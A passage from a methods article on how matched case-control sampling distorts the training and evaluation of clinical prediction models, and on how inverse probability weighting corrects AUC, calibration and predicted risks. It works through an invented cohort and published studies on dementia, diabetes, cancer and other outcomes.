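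Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on predictions from a hip-fracture network that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding, but a fall as large as the one in New York would have been easy to see. The Australian network first located the hip joint and then examined it at high resolution, whereas the New York network used a shrunken copy of the whole image. Badgeley's team thinks this and the Australian network's better training data explain the different results.

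Badgeley and colleagues accept that a system acting on its own can benefit from using patient and hospital variables. But a radiologist who combines the model's score with what they already know about the patient, such as age and a recent fall, will count that information twice if the score already reflects it. The team simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if they were independent, and got an AUC of 0.84. A model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86. The loss is small, and it comes from a simulation rather than from real radiologists.

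The COVID-19 and hip-fracture results come from particular networks, from 2024 and 2019 respectively, and newer models may extract more from the same recordings and images. Both studies also tested diagnostic models. Matching would change the pairs used to calculate a prognostic model's AUC in the same way, but how far the AUC fell would depend on the model and the matching factors, so a team would need to run the test on its own data.

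## Models trained on matched patients

Testing a finished model on matched patients changes only its score. Training on them also changes its predictions, because the model learns how age relates to the event in the sample, and the investigators created that relationship when they chose the controls.

### How older age comes to look protective

Suppose a team fits a logistic regression to the age-matched sample, with age group and the marker as predictors. This method works with odds, which are the number of patients with the event divided by the number without it. Among marker-positive patients in the full cohort, the odds are 320/800 = 0.400 for older patients and 100/1,560 = 0.064 for younger ones, so the odds ratio for older age is 6.24. In the matched sample, the odds are 320/200 = 1.6 and 100/40 = 2.5, so the odds ratio is 0.64, which makes older age appear protective. Both odds ratios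 are the same for marker-negative patients.

Matching alone would only make age look irrelevant. Half of the patients in each age group are cases, so a model with age as its only predictor has an odds ratio of 1. The reversal appears when the team adds the marker, which is positive in 65% of the older patients in the sample and 35% of the younger ones. A positive marker raises the predicted risk, so the marker alone would predict more cases among the older patients. Because cases are equally common in both age groups, the regression has to give older age a negative weight to fit the sample.

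The sampling fractions give the same figure. The investigators kept one in 4 of the older patients without the event and one in 39 of the younger ones, which multiplies the odds of the event by 4 in older patients and by 39 in younger ones. The odds ratio therefore changes from 6.24 to 6.24 × 4/39 = 0.64. A larger sample or a more flexible model would not help, because 0.64 is the correct ratio for data collected this way.

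The marker's odds ratio is 4.0 in both the cohort and the matched sample, because controls of the same age had the same chance of selection whatever their marker result. A team can therefore use matched data to estimate how strongly the marker predicts the event among patients of the same age, as long as the model includes age.

| Training data | Odds ratio, older age | Odds ratio, marker | AUC on data of the same design | AUC in the full cohort | Mean predicted risk in the full cohort |
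|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full cohort | 6.24 | 4.0 | 0.807 | 0.807 | 6.0% |
| Cases and random controls | 6.24 | 4.0 | 0.807 | 0.807 | 36.1% |
| Cases and age-matched controls | 0.64 | 4.0 | 0.670 | 0.650 | 45.6% |
| The same, with age left out | none | 3.5 | 0.650 | 0.724 | 41.8% |

Random controls multiply every patient's predicted odds by the same amount (9,400/600, or 15.7), so the predicted risks are far too high but the ranking is right. Matched controls also distort the ranking. The matched model gives younger marker-positive patients a risk of 71% (truly 6.0%) and older marker-positive patients a risk of 62% (truly 28.6%), so it ranks the younger patients higher. Its lowest prediction is 28.6%, so doctors who treat patients at a predicted risk of 10% or more would treat all 10,000. If a clinic could treat only the 1,120 highest-ranked patients, it would reach 320 of the 600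 patients with future events using the cohort-trained model, but only about 67 using the matched model.

The team's own test on matched patients does not reveal this. In that test, this model has an AUC of 0.670, compared with 0.650 for a model without age. In the full cohort the order reverses, and the model that includes age performs worse than either age or the marker alone.

Leaving age out is safer in this example, though it removes the best single predictor. Conditional logistic regression, the usual method for individually matched data, has much the same effect because it compares patients only within matched sets and so gives no estimate for age. Leaving age out may not be enough in a model with thousands of diagnosis and prescription codes, because some codes partly indicate age. A code for cataract surgery, for example, can get a negative weight in the same way that age did.

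### Dementia and diabetes models rebuilt from insurance claims

Reps et al. (2021) used real patient data to measure how much case-control training worsens a model's predictions. They rebuilt two published case-control models, one for dementia and one for type 2 diabetes, from a US database of insurance claims. For each disease they also trained a cohort model, which predicted at a visit to a healthcare provider whether a patient would have a first diagnosis within three years. All four models were logistic regressions with a lasso penalty, which removes predictors that contribute little. They were then tested on later patients at an ordinary visit, when a clinic might use them. The dementia test included 12.3 million patients and the diabetes test included 8.9 million.

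| Model | AUC on held-out data of the same design | AUC in later patients | Mean predicted risk | Observed risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dementia, case-control | 0.657 | 0.560 | 23.95% | 0.84% |
| Dementia, cohort | 0.944 | 0.897 | 0.70% | 0.84% |
| Diabetes, case-control | 0.833 | 0.733 | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| Diabetes, cohort | 0.742 | 0.727 | 1.6% | 2.8% |

The case-control dementia model was only slightly better than guessing and overestimated the average risk more than 28-fold. The case-control diabetes model ranked patients as well as the cohort diabetes model.

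The matching factors explain most of this difference. The dementia study matched each case to four controls of the same age and gender. Age was a candidate predictor in the regression, but it no longer distinguished cases from controls, and the final model did not include it. The diabetes study matched each case to ten controls on location and time of enrolment in the insurance plan, neither of which is closely related to diabetes. Older age remained a predictor in both diabetes models.

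Both case-control models overestimated risk, because the average prediction roughly follows the share of cases in the training data, which was 24% for dementia and 9% for diabetes. The cohort diabetes model was also poorly calibrated, but it underestimated risk. It predicted an average risk of 1.6% when 2.8% of patients developed the disease, an O/E ratio of 1.75. Reps et al. attribute the underestimate to a change in recorded diabetes over time, which a switch to a new system of diagnosis codes may have exaggerated.

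The two dementia models also used different parts of each patient's record, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of matching. The case-control model took its predictors from two to three years before the index date, while the cohort model used the final year. Recent memory complaints could help only the cohort model. The later patients needed only one year of earlier records, so if the team kept the original window for the case-control model, some of these patients would have had no records in it.

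Scores within five-year age bands, where age itself can contribute little, help to separate these effects:

| Age | Cohort dementia model | Case-control dementia model |
|---|---:|---:|
| All ages | 0.897 | 0.560 |
| 25–29 | 0.683 | 0.520 |
| 40–44 | 0.699 | 0.604 |
| 60–64 | 0.720 | 0.671 |
| 70–74 | 0.666 | 0.642 |
| 80–84 | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| 85–89 | 0.613 | 0.616 |

The gap is 0.049 at ages 60 to 64, compared with 0.337 over all ages. Reps et al. are probably right that losing age as a predictor caused most of the overall gap, but something else must explain the gaps within the younger bands. It could be the different windows or the scarcity of training data on younger people, since the matched sample consisted mainly of people old enough to develop dementia.

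The cohort model scores 0.897 overall but no higher than 0.726 within any age band, so much of its performance comes from the association between dementia and old age. This is an advantage if the target population is all adults, but the model would be much less useful in a memory clinic.

### Cases without enough controls

Matching can also remove cases. Reps et al. found 118,694 eligible patients with dementia, but only 11,016 had the four controls the design required. The team dropped the other 91%. If the cases they kept differed from those they dropped in health or use of care, the model learned from an unrepresentative group. The paper does not compare the two groups, so the size of this effect is unknown.

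In the invented cohort, older cases are more likely than younger ones to be dropped for lack of controls. The cohort has 1,600 older patients without the event, exactly enough to give each of the 400 older cases four controls. If the investigators require five, they can match only 320 older cases and must discard 80. They can keep all 200 younger cases, because 7,800 younger patients are available as controls. The correct model now flags 256 of the 520 remaining cases, so its sensitivity falls from 53.3% to 49.2%.

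Cases discarded for lack of a match tend to come from groups in which the event is common or controls are scarce. Each added matching factor makes suitable controls harder to find. A team can avoid most of the loss by accepting a variable number of controls per case, but it should still report how many cases it dropped and how they differed from those it kept.

Requiring a long medical history can have an even greater effect. In *Longitudinal analysis of electronic health records*, Zhong, Jia and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that precede Alzheimer's disease. They required ten years of earlier records and excluded any case with fewer than four controls. Of 446,291 people with the diagnosis in a US claims database, 43,508 entered the analysis, and the share diagnosed before age 65 fell from 12% to 4%. They aimed to find associations, but a prediction model trained on these patients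 would have had very few early-onset cases to learn from.

### Recent models trained on matched records

Researchers still train models on matched records, even large neural networks that could easily use the full population. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes a model built from the records of about five million patients in Taiwan and the United States. For each of 11 cancers and cardiovascular diseases, its developers matched patients without the disease to patients with it by age and gender. Population health management means finding the people at highest risk among everyone a health system covers, and a model needs to use age to do that.

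Wallensten, Wachtler and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning to detect Alzheimer's disease with data on drugs and diagnoses*, used primary-care records from Stockholm and matched ten controls to each case by age and sex. Their models had AUCs of 0.748 to 0.816 within four groups defined by sex and age. The positive predictive values were between 20% and 35% in a sample where one person in 11 was a case. For women over 69, sensitivity was 79% and specificity was 66%. If one woman in 100 were going to receive the diagnosis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 2.3%.

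Some teams match patients for reasons beyond convenience. *Predicting cardiovascular disease risk using retinal optical coherence tomography imaging* (2025) matched three controls to each case on age and sex, partly to stop the model from detecting age or sex in an eye scan and using that as a shortcut. But estimating a patient's risk still requires combining the model's score with age and sex, and the weights for age and sex can't be estimated from the matched sample.

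In *How Deep is the Signal*, Raviez, Wang and Delaney (2026) trained a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, to predict colorectal cancer from general-practice records in London. They matched controls on sex, birth year and length of registration. The AUC was 0.551 with two years of records and peaked at 0.590 with 18 years. The researchers say these figures are not comparable with those of clinical models from cohort studies, because matching neutralised age and sex, two of the strongest predictors of this cancer. They wanted to know how many years of history are useful, so they compared different lengths of history in the same patients with the same model. Matching does not undermine that comparison, but the answer applies only to information beyond age and sex.

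### Dating the prediction by the event

The case-control diabetes model kept age as a predictor, yet its AUC fell from 0.833 on its own test data to 0.733 in later patients. One possible reason is the choice of index date, since the model used each case's records up to the day before diagnosis. Its predictors included glycosuria (sugar in the urine), which Reps et al. note may be a symptom of existing diabetes.

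The invented cohort avoids this problem because everyone's marker comes from the index date. Suppose a symptom is present in 80% of future cases during the six months before the event, and in 5% of patients at any other time. A study that instead measures the symptom in cases just before the event would find a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, for an AUC of 0.875.

A doctor sees the same patients at the index date, up to five years before the event. If events occur at an even rate, only 60 of the 600 patients have theirs within the next six months. The symptom is present in 48 of those 60 and in 27 of the other 540, so its sensitivity is 75/600, or 12.5%, and its AUC is 0.54. The symptom is a good sign of an event in the next few months but nearly useless for predicting risk over five years.

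In *Temporal bias in case-control design*, Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) call this error temporal bias. They distinguish it from selection bias because it concerns when a study observes patients, rather than which patients it includes. A team can make either error without the other, but the two are closely related. If each day in a patient's life is a separate opportunity to make a prediction, dating cases by their event selects days according to the outcome.

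Their clearest demonstration uses childbirth, since the time course of pregnancy is well known. From US insurance claims for 2015, they took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 who did not give birth that year, matched on age and postal area. They gave the models one month of records for each woman. In the case-control version, this was the month three months before delivery, or before an arbitrary date for controls. In the cohort version, it was January for everyone. They tried three combinations:

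| Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records dated from delivery | Records dated from delivery | Highest AUC |
| Records dated from delivery | January records | AUC collapsed |
| January records | January records | Intermediate AUC |

Models trained on the months before delivery had learned to recognise pregnancy. Most women who gave birth late in the year were not yet pregnant in January, or had no sign of it in their records, so these models predicted with high confidence that they would not give birth. Models trained on January records gave appropriately uncertain predictions for these women. Among models trained on records from before delivery, a recurrent neural network did better than logistic regression on test records from the same period but worse on January records, because the more powerful model had learned more patterns that did not carry over.

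All three combinations used the same matched women in equal numbers, so matching can't explain the differences between them. But Yuan and colleagues chose pregnancy as an extreme case because the records change abruptly at conception. The drop would usually be smaller for a disease that develops over decades.

Yuan and colleagues also re-examined the link that the INTERHEART study reported between heart attacks and lipoprotein(a), a protein in the blood. INTERHEART measured the protein in patients who had come to hospital with a heart attack. Yuan and colleagues simulated the association it would have found by measuring the same patients at a random earlier time. If the protein had risen gradually from a healthy level, the association would have been 17% to 64% as strong as reported, depending on the starting level and the shape of the rise. If it had jumped almost at the start of the simulated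 period and then stayed constant, the association would have been almost unchanged.

These simulations show how much the timing could matter, but not that it did. The team found that repeated measurements in 7,128 hospital patients varied considerably within the same person, with an average standard deviation of 12.2 mg/dl around an overall mean of 49.4, so the level isn't constant. Showing that it rises before a heart attack would require regular measurements from people who later had one.

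The error also occurs without matching. In *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) trained models on intensive-care records and tested them under conditions that resembled real use. For death in hospital, models trained on examples dated back from death or discharge had an AUC of 0.831, compared with 0.882 for models trained on examples dated forward from admission. For low blood potassium, the figures were 0.740 and 0.829. Using dates that depend on the outcome therefore made the models worse, and it also inflated their scores when the test data used the same dates.

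### Leaving a gap before the diagnosis

Many teams try to solve this problem by discarding the last months before the diagnosis. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2026), for instance, sets the index date for each cancer patient exactly 12 months before the diagnosis. This excludes tests that doctors ordered because they suspected cancer. But doctors can't know which patients are 12 months from a diagnosis, so the score describes a situation they can't identify in a clinic. The study set the index date for controls 24 months before their last recorded condition, which could create further differences between the groups that are unrelated to cancer.

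The time between prediction and diagnosis can matter more than the choice of model. *Early prediction of Alzheimer's disease using longitudinal electronic health records* (2026), a study of US veterans, counted words related to cognitive problems in doctors' notes. The AUC was 0.577 ten years before diagnosis and 0.861 one day before it. A patient at a clinic could be at either point, or might never develop the disease, so neither figure measures how well the model would work for a doctor that day.

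A gap of a few months may also be too short to exclude visits that led to the diagnosis. Wallensten and colleagues set their index date six months before diagnosis and left out the most recent visits. Women who later had an Alzheimer's diagnosis still averaged 24 visits in the earlier of two one-year periods and 43 in the later one, while the controls' average rose only from 11 to 12. The number of visits was one of the model's strongest predictors, and it may partly reflect doctors already investigating the patient's memory.

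*Advancing healthcare allocation and prevention of disability* (2025) leaves no gap between the index date and the diagnosis. The index date is the day disability was diagnosed for participants who became disabled, and a random date for the others. The paper describes this as simulating the moment when someone assesses a person's risk of disability. In practice, an assessor would see most future cases months or years before diagnosis, when their records looked more like everyone else's.

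### An index date that a clinician could know

The remedy is to choose an index date that a clinician could identify without knowing what happens next. Reps et al. suggest a patient's first visit in a given year for a model of disease onset, the first diagnosis for a model of progression, and the first prescription for a model of side effects. In a hospital, the index date could be 12 hours after admission. The same rule must apply to patients who go on to have the event and to those who don't.

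If a hospital will run the model at every visit, a team can use every visit as an index date. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* (2026) does this, takes predictors only from earlier records, and keeps the natural event rate in the test data. No patient appears in both the training and test sets. Patients with many visits count many times, which is appropriate if the score is meant to measure performance per prediction rather than per patient.

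*A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* (2026) takes one random day for each patient with heart failure, between the diagnosis and the end of observation. Observation ends at death, so the range of possible days depends on later survival, although according to the paper no step in the sampling did.

Suppose one patient dies a year after diagnosis and another survives for the ten years the study observes them and for at least a year afterwards. Together they have 11 years of possible index dates, and death follows within a year for the dates in one of those years, or 9%. Picking one day from each patient gives a one-year death rate of 50%. This sampling over-represents days from patients who die early, so the predicted risks will tend to be too high. Using a fixed calendar date or the first eligible visit as the index date avoids this.

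Yuan and colleagues offer two options for teams that want to keep a case-control design. A team can randomly vary the interval between the records and the event, up to a maximum that covers the whole development of the disease, or it can take several periods from each patient's history and weight them by how common they are. Both options require long records and some idea of how slowly the disease develops. The problem is easier to solve in a nested case-control study with stored blood, because the index date can be the day the patient gave the sample, regardless of which patients the team later selects for testing.

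### Newer comparisons of the two designs

The asthma study in which case-control models scored higher than cohort models is an example of event-based dating. Its controls were a random sample of visits, so the loss of matched predictors can't explain the gap. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* attributes the higher score mainly to the dates. Predictors for cases were measured back from the asthma attack, and each control was assigned the attack date of a case. The cohort models made their predictions at an ordinary asthma visit. This explanation is plausible, but only testing the case-control models on the cohort patients could have shown whether the models had learned anything useful for an ordinary visit.

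In *Cohort Versus Nested Case-Control Design for Prediction Models of Rare Outcomes*, Fan, Azadnajafabad and colleagues (2026) compared two cohort designs and five nested case-control designs for predicting early-onset gastrointestinal cancer, using three kinds of model. They tested all of them on the same later cohort, which represented the intended use. Between 0.12% and 0.17% of patients in the training cohorts developed the cancer within two years, compared with about 9% in the matched samples.

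The nested case-control designs generally scored higher on their own data, as in the earlier studies, but neither they nor the cohort designs were consistently better in the later cohort. The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, for which guessing scores about as much as the event rate. With lasso regression, a cohort design did best, at 0.068. With XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and with a neural network, nested case-control samples dated by the diagnosis did best, at 0.086 and 0.070.

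This is evidence that cohort training does not always produce better rankings of patients. Two features of the task may have helped the nested designs. Early-onset cancer limits the range of ages, so matching on age would reduce performance less than it did for dementia. A two-year horizon also favours models that find patients whose symptoms have already begun, which event-based dating trains them to do. Scores generally fell as the required interval before diagnosis grew longer. Before recalibration, the predicted risks were much too high in the later cohort. Recalibration brought them closer to the observed rates and largely preserved the ranking, but some error remained.

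## Correcting scores and risks from a matched sample

Investigators who match controls to cases keep some kinds of patient far more often than others. If they know how often they keep each kind, they can correct every score for the matching. For the invented cohort, they need only four counts from the membership list: 400 older and 200 younger patients who had the event, and 1,600 older and 7,800 younger patients who did not. They don't need to measure the marker in the 8,800 patients they left out.

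### Weighting the sample back to the cohort

The first step is to recover the cohort's counts for each combination of outcome and matching factors. Dividing the number sampled by the number in the cohort gives each patient's sampling probability, which is 100% for cases (600 of 600), 25% for older controls (400 of 1,600) and 2.6% for younger controls (200 of 7,800). The inverse probability weights are therefore 1, 4 and 39, and the weights of all sampled patients add up to 10,000, the size of the cohort.

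The team then recalculates every score by summing patients' weights instead of counting patients. The matched sample has 240 controls with a positive marker. The 200 older ones count as 800 and the 40 younger ones as 1,560, for a total of 2,360 false positives, the same as in the cohort. The marker's specificity is then 7,040/9,400, or 74.9%, and its PPV is 420/2,780, or 15.1%.

The AUC needs a weight for each pair of patients, and Zhang and colleagues use one divided by the probability that both patients entered the sample. If the investigators drew cases and controls independently, the pair's weight is the product of the two patients' weights. Every case here has a weight of 1, so each pair takes the weight of its control. An older marker-positive case has 400 controls at lower predicted risk. The 200 older controls count as 800 and the 200 younger ones as 7,800, for a total of 8,600, as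 in the cohort. With these weights, the correct model's AUC returns to 0.807.

The weights have to follow the matching. A team that knew only the overall event rate might give all 600 controls the same weight, 9,400/600 or about 15.7:

| Score | Same weight for every control | Weights of 4 and 39 (equal to the target population) |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positives, marker | 3,760 | 2,360 |
| PPV of a positive marker | 10.0% | 15.1% |
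| Specificity of the correct model at 10% | 66.7% | 91.5% |
| AUC, age | 0.500 | 0.748 |
| AUC, marker | 0.650 | 0.724 |
| AUC, correct model | 0.583 | 0.807 |
| O/E ratio, correct model | 0.44 | 1.0 |

The common weight restores the event rate but leaves too many older controls, so the AUCs don't change. The correct model now appears to overestimate risk more than twofold.

Cases also need weights if the investigators could not use all of them. A design with five controls per case would discard 80 of the 400 older cases for lack of controls. Weighting each of the remaining 320 by 1.25 brings the correct model's sensitivity from 49.2% back to 53.3%. Giving all 520 remaining cases the same weight would leave it at 49.2%. The correction assumes that the discarded cases resembled the older cases who stayed.

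Weighting also matters for net benefit, a score that compares the good a model does with the harm of unnecessary treatment. If *p* is the risk at which doctors treat and *n* is the number of patients, then

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

At a threshold of 10%, the harm of one unnecessary treatment is a ninth of the benefit of correctly treating one case. The correct model has 320 true positives and a weighted total of 800 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.032 − 0.009 = 0.023. Treating all 10,000 patients has a net benefit of −0.044, so the model is clearly worth using. Without weights, the net benefit is 0.248 for the model and 0.444 for treating everyone, and a hospital would wrongly conclude that it didn't need the model.

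### Converting the predicted risks

A model trained on the matched sample also needs its predictions corrected. The sampling multiplied each patient's odds of being a case by the control weight for that age group, so the team divides the predicted odds by that weight. Younger marker-positive patients have odds of 100/40 = 2.5 in the sample. Dividing by their weight of 39 gives odds of 0.064, which is a risk of 6.0%.

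The textbook correction for case-control data applies the same adjustment to every patient. The analyst subtracts the log odds of being a case in the sample from the model's intercept and adds the log odds of the event in the cohort. In this example, that divides every patient's predicted odds by 15.7.

| Group | Odds in the matched sample | Risk after dividing by 4 or 39 | Risk after dividing by 15.7 |
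|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older, marker positive | 1.6 | 28.6% | 9.3% |
| Older, marker negative | 0.4 | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| Younger, marker positive | 2.5 | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Younger, marker negative | 0.625 | 1.6% | 3.8% |

With random controls, correcting only the intercept is exactly right, because every patient without the event had the same chance of selection. After matching on age, that chance depends on age, so the age coefficient is wrong as well as the intercept. Changing the intercept moves all the risks up or down together, so it can't restore the ranking of older patients above younger ones.

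The usual check on average risk would miss this error, because the wrongly corrected model predicts 597 events in the full cohort and 600 occur, an O/E ratio of about 1. But doctors using this model with a treatment threshold of 10% would treat all 1,660 younger marker-positive patients and no older ones. The treated patients would account for 100 of the 600 future events, compared with 320 under the correct model.

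Dividing by a weight is easy with two age groups. For matching factors with many values, Bansal and Pepe give a two-stage method that needs the outcome and the ordinary predictors for everyone in the cohort, but the new marker only for the sample. The team fits three regressions and combines their log odds:

corrected log odds = (all predictors, sample) − (ordinary predictors, sample) + (ordinary predictors, cohort).

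The first two terms give what the marker adds for a patient with given ordinary predictors, which matching does not change. The third gives the true relationship between those predictors and the event. For a younger marker-positive patient, the odds in the sample are 2.5 when the marker is used and 1 when it is ignored, and the odds in the cohort are 200/7,800. The corrected odds are 2.5/1 × 200/7,800 = 0.064, as before.

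When Bansal and Pepe used the single correction on matched data instead, adding a useful marker seemed to make the model worse, because they took the old model's score from the whole cohort and the new model's score from the matched sample. Doing the same in the invented cohort would compare 0.748 for age with 0.670 for the best combination of age and marker. Teams that take both scores from the matched sample usually exaggerate the gain instead. *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* (Pepe, Fan and colleagues, 2012) reports simulations where this happens. Readers of a matched study therefore can't correct a reported gain by assuming it is always too large.

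Another option is to apply the correction while fitting the model. Zhang and colleagues add a fixed term for each matching group, which in the invented cohort would be log 4 for older patients and log 39 for younger ones. In their simulations, this gave more precise coefficients than weighting alone. But it requires the regression to have the right form, whereas weighting alone converges on the result the same regression would give in the full cohort, even if that form is wrong.

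### When patients have different lengths of follow-up

When investigators draw controls at the time each case occurs, people observed for longer have more chances of being selected. The sampling probability must therefore account for every case for which a person was eligible to be a control.

The usual formula, which works like the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival, multiplies the chances of being passed over. If the investigators draw *m* controls per case, and *n*ⱼ people (including the case) were at risk and met the matching criteria when case *j* occurred, then person *i* enters the sample as a control with probability

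pᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − m/(nⱼ − 1)),

where the product covers only the cases for which person *i* was eligible. Suppose the investigators draw one control per case, and a patient was eligible for three cases whose matched risk sets had 11, 9 and 6 members. The chance of being passed over each time is 0.9 × 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.63, so the sampling probability is 0.37 and the weight is 2.7. A patient who left the cohort after the first of these cases had a sampling probability of only 0.1 and gets a weight of 10.

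Analysts can also estimate the probabilities with a regression. They take everyone in the cohort who did not have the event and use length of follow-up and the matching factors to predict who became a control. A common choice is a generalized additive model, which fits smooth curves where ordinary regression fits straight lines.

Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues set out how to use these weights in each score. For times to an event, the counterpart of the AUC is the C-index, the proportion of usable pairs in which the patient with the shorter time to the event had the higher predicted risk. A pair is usable if at least one of the two had the event and the data show who would have had it first. The weighted version is

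C = Σ wₖCₖ / Σ wₖ(Cₖ + Dₖ),

where *w*ₖ is the weight of patient *k*, and *C*ₖ and *D*ₖ are the numbers of correctly and wrongly ordered pairs counted for that patient. Anyone writing code for this should check how it treats the two members of a pair. Multiplying their weights gives the correct model its true score of 0.807 in the invented cohort, but counting each pair once under each member amounts to adding the weights, and gives 0.793.

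The observed risk in the O/E ratio can come from the full cohort, since the team knows everyone's outcome. The expected risk is the weighted average of the model's predictions in the sample. A calibration plot uses weighted averages in the same way, within groups of similar predicted risk.

For PPV and net benefit, analysts use a weighted Kaplan–Meier curve to estimate the proportion of flagged patients who have the event within the time horizon. At each event time, they divide the total weight of the patients who have the event then by the total weight of those still at risk. Multiplying the curve's estimate of the proportion by the total weight of all flagged patients gives the number of true positives, and the remaining weight is the number of false positives. These weights correct only for how controls were sampled, so patients who left the cohort early for reasons related to their health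 need a separate correction.

### A test in the Rotterdam Study

Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues checked the weighted scores in a cohort where they already knew the correct values. They used 4,377 women from the Rotterdam Study, a population cohort of older Dutch people. Within ten years of joining, 163 of the women developed breast cancer. The model was BOADICEA, which predicts breast cancer from age, family history, other personal risk factors and a score based on 313 genetic variants.

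The team drew samples of 163 cases and 163 controls in three ways: without matching, matched on which of three recruitment waves a woman had joined, and matched on six categories of predicted risk calculated without the genetic score. It drew 100 samples for each design. The results for the unmatched design were:

| Score | Full cohort | Samples, unweighted | Samples, weighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
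| C-index | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| O/E ratio | 1.69 | 18.38 | 1.68 |

The O/E ratio of 18.38 is obviously wrong, because half the women in each sample had cancer while the model predicted an average risk below 3%. The C-index of 0.61 is more dangerous because it looks plausible. The unweighted calibration slope was also misleading. It was below 1, which suggests predictions that are too extreme, but the slope in the full cohort was 1.19, so BOADICEA's predictions were not extreme enough.

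The C-index fell even in samples without matching, although choosing controls at random leaves an AUC unchanged. The paper attributes this to drawing controls from the women still at risk, which matches them on time and so weakens the link between the outcome and any predictor related to time. Pairs of two cases probably contribute as well. They make up about 2% of the pairs in the full cohort but about a third in a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, and a ten-year model gives little information about which of two women will develop cancer first. If the model ordered those pairs no better than chance, its C-index would drop from 0.65 to about 0.60.

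Matching on predicted risk made the unweighted scores even more biased, while matching on recruitment wave, which was only weakly related to BOADICEA's predictions, made less difference. Weighting corrected the scores under all three designs, even though each sample contained less than 8% of the cohort.

The unweighted samples also understated the benefit of the genetic score. Adding the score raised the C-index by 10 points (on a scale where 100 is perfect) in both the full cohort and the weighted samples. Without weights, the gain was 7 points in the unmatched samples and 4 in those matched on predicted risk. A health service using the unweighted matched samples to decide whether to pay for genetic testing would have seen less than half the gain.

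The error here is an underestimate, although Pepe and colleagues found that matched designs exaggerate a marker's added value. Their result depends on strong existing predictors losing their predictive power through matching. BOADICEA without the genetic score was weak in these women, with a C-index of about 0.55, so it had little predictive power for matching to remove.

The Rotterdam samples are good evidence for weighting under favourable conditions, but closer matching is harder to correct. The Rotterdam matching categories were broad, with plenty of women in each, and the researchers replaced any control that a case lost when they removed duplicates. Kaplan–Meier-type weights, logistic regression and generalized additive models all gave similar results.

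### Confidence intervals and cross-validation

A matched sample also needs its own resampling method. Analysts often estimate a score's uncertainty with the bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw patients from the data with replacement and recalculate the score. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues recommend drawing whole case-control pairs, so that each new sample has the same structure as the original. For frequency matching, the equivalent is to draw cases and controls separately within each matching group.

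The same rule applies to cross-validation, where a team repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The team should keep each case and its controls in the same part and weight every test score. Otherwise it will choose the model that does best on matched patients. In the invented cohort, it would again choose the marker alone over the correct model.

Resampling the matched sets captures only the uncertainty from the patients in the sample. A full confidence interval should also reflect that the cohort is a sample from a larger population. For the PPV, Zhang and colleagues divide the whole cohort into ten random groups, leave out one at a time and recalculate the weights and the score. The R package *iCARE* calculates a weighted AUC and its confidence interval for nested case-control studies.

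Data from the rest of the cohort can also make the estimate more precise. The team scores a model that uses only the ordinary predictors, first in the full cohort and then in the weighted sample. If that model's AUC happens to be higher in the sample, the new model's AUC is probably too high as well, so the team lowers it accordingly. In simulated cohorts of 10,000 with 600 patients sampled and an event rate of 8%, Zhang and colleagues recovered 85% to 90% of the precision of the full cohort this way, compared with 20% to 55% for ordinary weights. The improvement was smaller in real data on 1,998 Taiwanese patients with precancerous lesions of the mouth, where the adjusted AUC from a sample matched on predicted risk was at most 1.35 times as efficient as an ordinary weighted AUC from random controls.

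### When the source cohort is unknown

An ordinary case-control study has no list of members to count from, so the weights have to come from outside data. A census can supply the age and sex distribution of the population, and a disease registry can supply the event rate in each group. The accuracy of the corrected score then depends on how well those sources match the patients. If the outside data put the share of older people among those without the event at 25%, when the true figure is 17%, the correct model's weighted AUC would be 0.771 instead of 0.807.

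In a commentary on a lung cancer model from Montreal, Ten Haaf and Steyerberg describe how much can go wrong. Karp and colleagues, who developed the model, had 1,288 controls matched on age and sex, and weighted them to represent a population of more than three million. The weighting changed the coefficients for the matching factors, as intended. The odds ratio rose from 1.1 to 3.4 for each decade of age and from 0.7 to 1.2 for male sex.

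But the odds ratio for smoking also rose, from 10.1 to 31.5, although smoking was not a matching variable. In the invented cohort, by contrast, the marker's odds ratio is 4.0 with or without weights. The threefold rise in the smoking odds ratio could mean that smoking has different effects at different ages, or that a few heavily weighted controls dominate the estimate. The C-index rose from 0.81 to 0.89, but this increase can be trusted only if the weights are right.

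Their main objection is that the weights assume everyone in the same age and sex group was equally likely to take part as a control. The Montreal developers allowed the response rate to differ between men and women but not by age or anything else. If smokers were less willing to take part than non-smokers, for example, the sample would have too few smoking controls, and weighting by age and sex would not correct this. The developers also assumed that the study had found every case in the city.

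A team also cannot check the calibration of such a model with the data it has, because the check requires observed event rates among people with similar predictions. A study that selects cases and controls separately does not provide those rates. The developers and their critics agree that the model needs testing in a cohort whose absolute risks are known.

If no suitable outside data exist, a team can still compare patients within matched sets. Brentnall, Cuzick and colleagues (2014), in *A concordance index for matched case-control studies with applications in cancer risk*, define an index as the proportion of within-set comparisons in which the case has a higher value than the control. The index works even when investigators matched on something that censuses don't record, such as the doctor's surgery a patient attends. It is a form of covariate-adjusted AUC and has the same limits.

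One of their examples is a lung cancer risk score from Liverpool, developed on 579 cases with two controls each, matched on age and gender. The AUC was about 0.7 when analysts ignored the matching and 0.80 within matched sets. Two validation datasets without age matching also gave AUCs close to 0.8. This agreement suggests that 0.7 was too low, though it is partly a coincidence, because an AUC within matched sets measures something different from an AUC in people of mixed ages.

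### Where the weights break down

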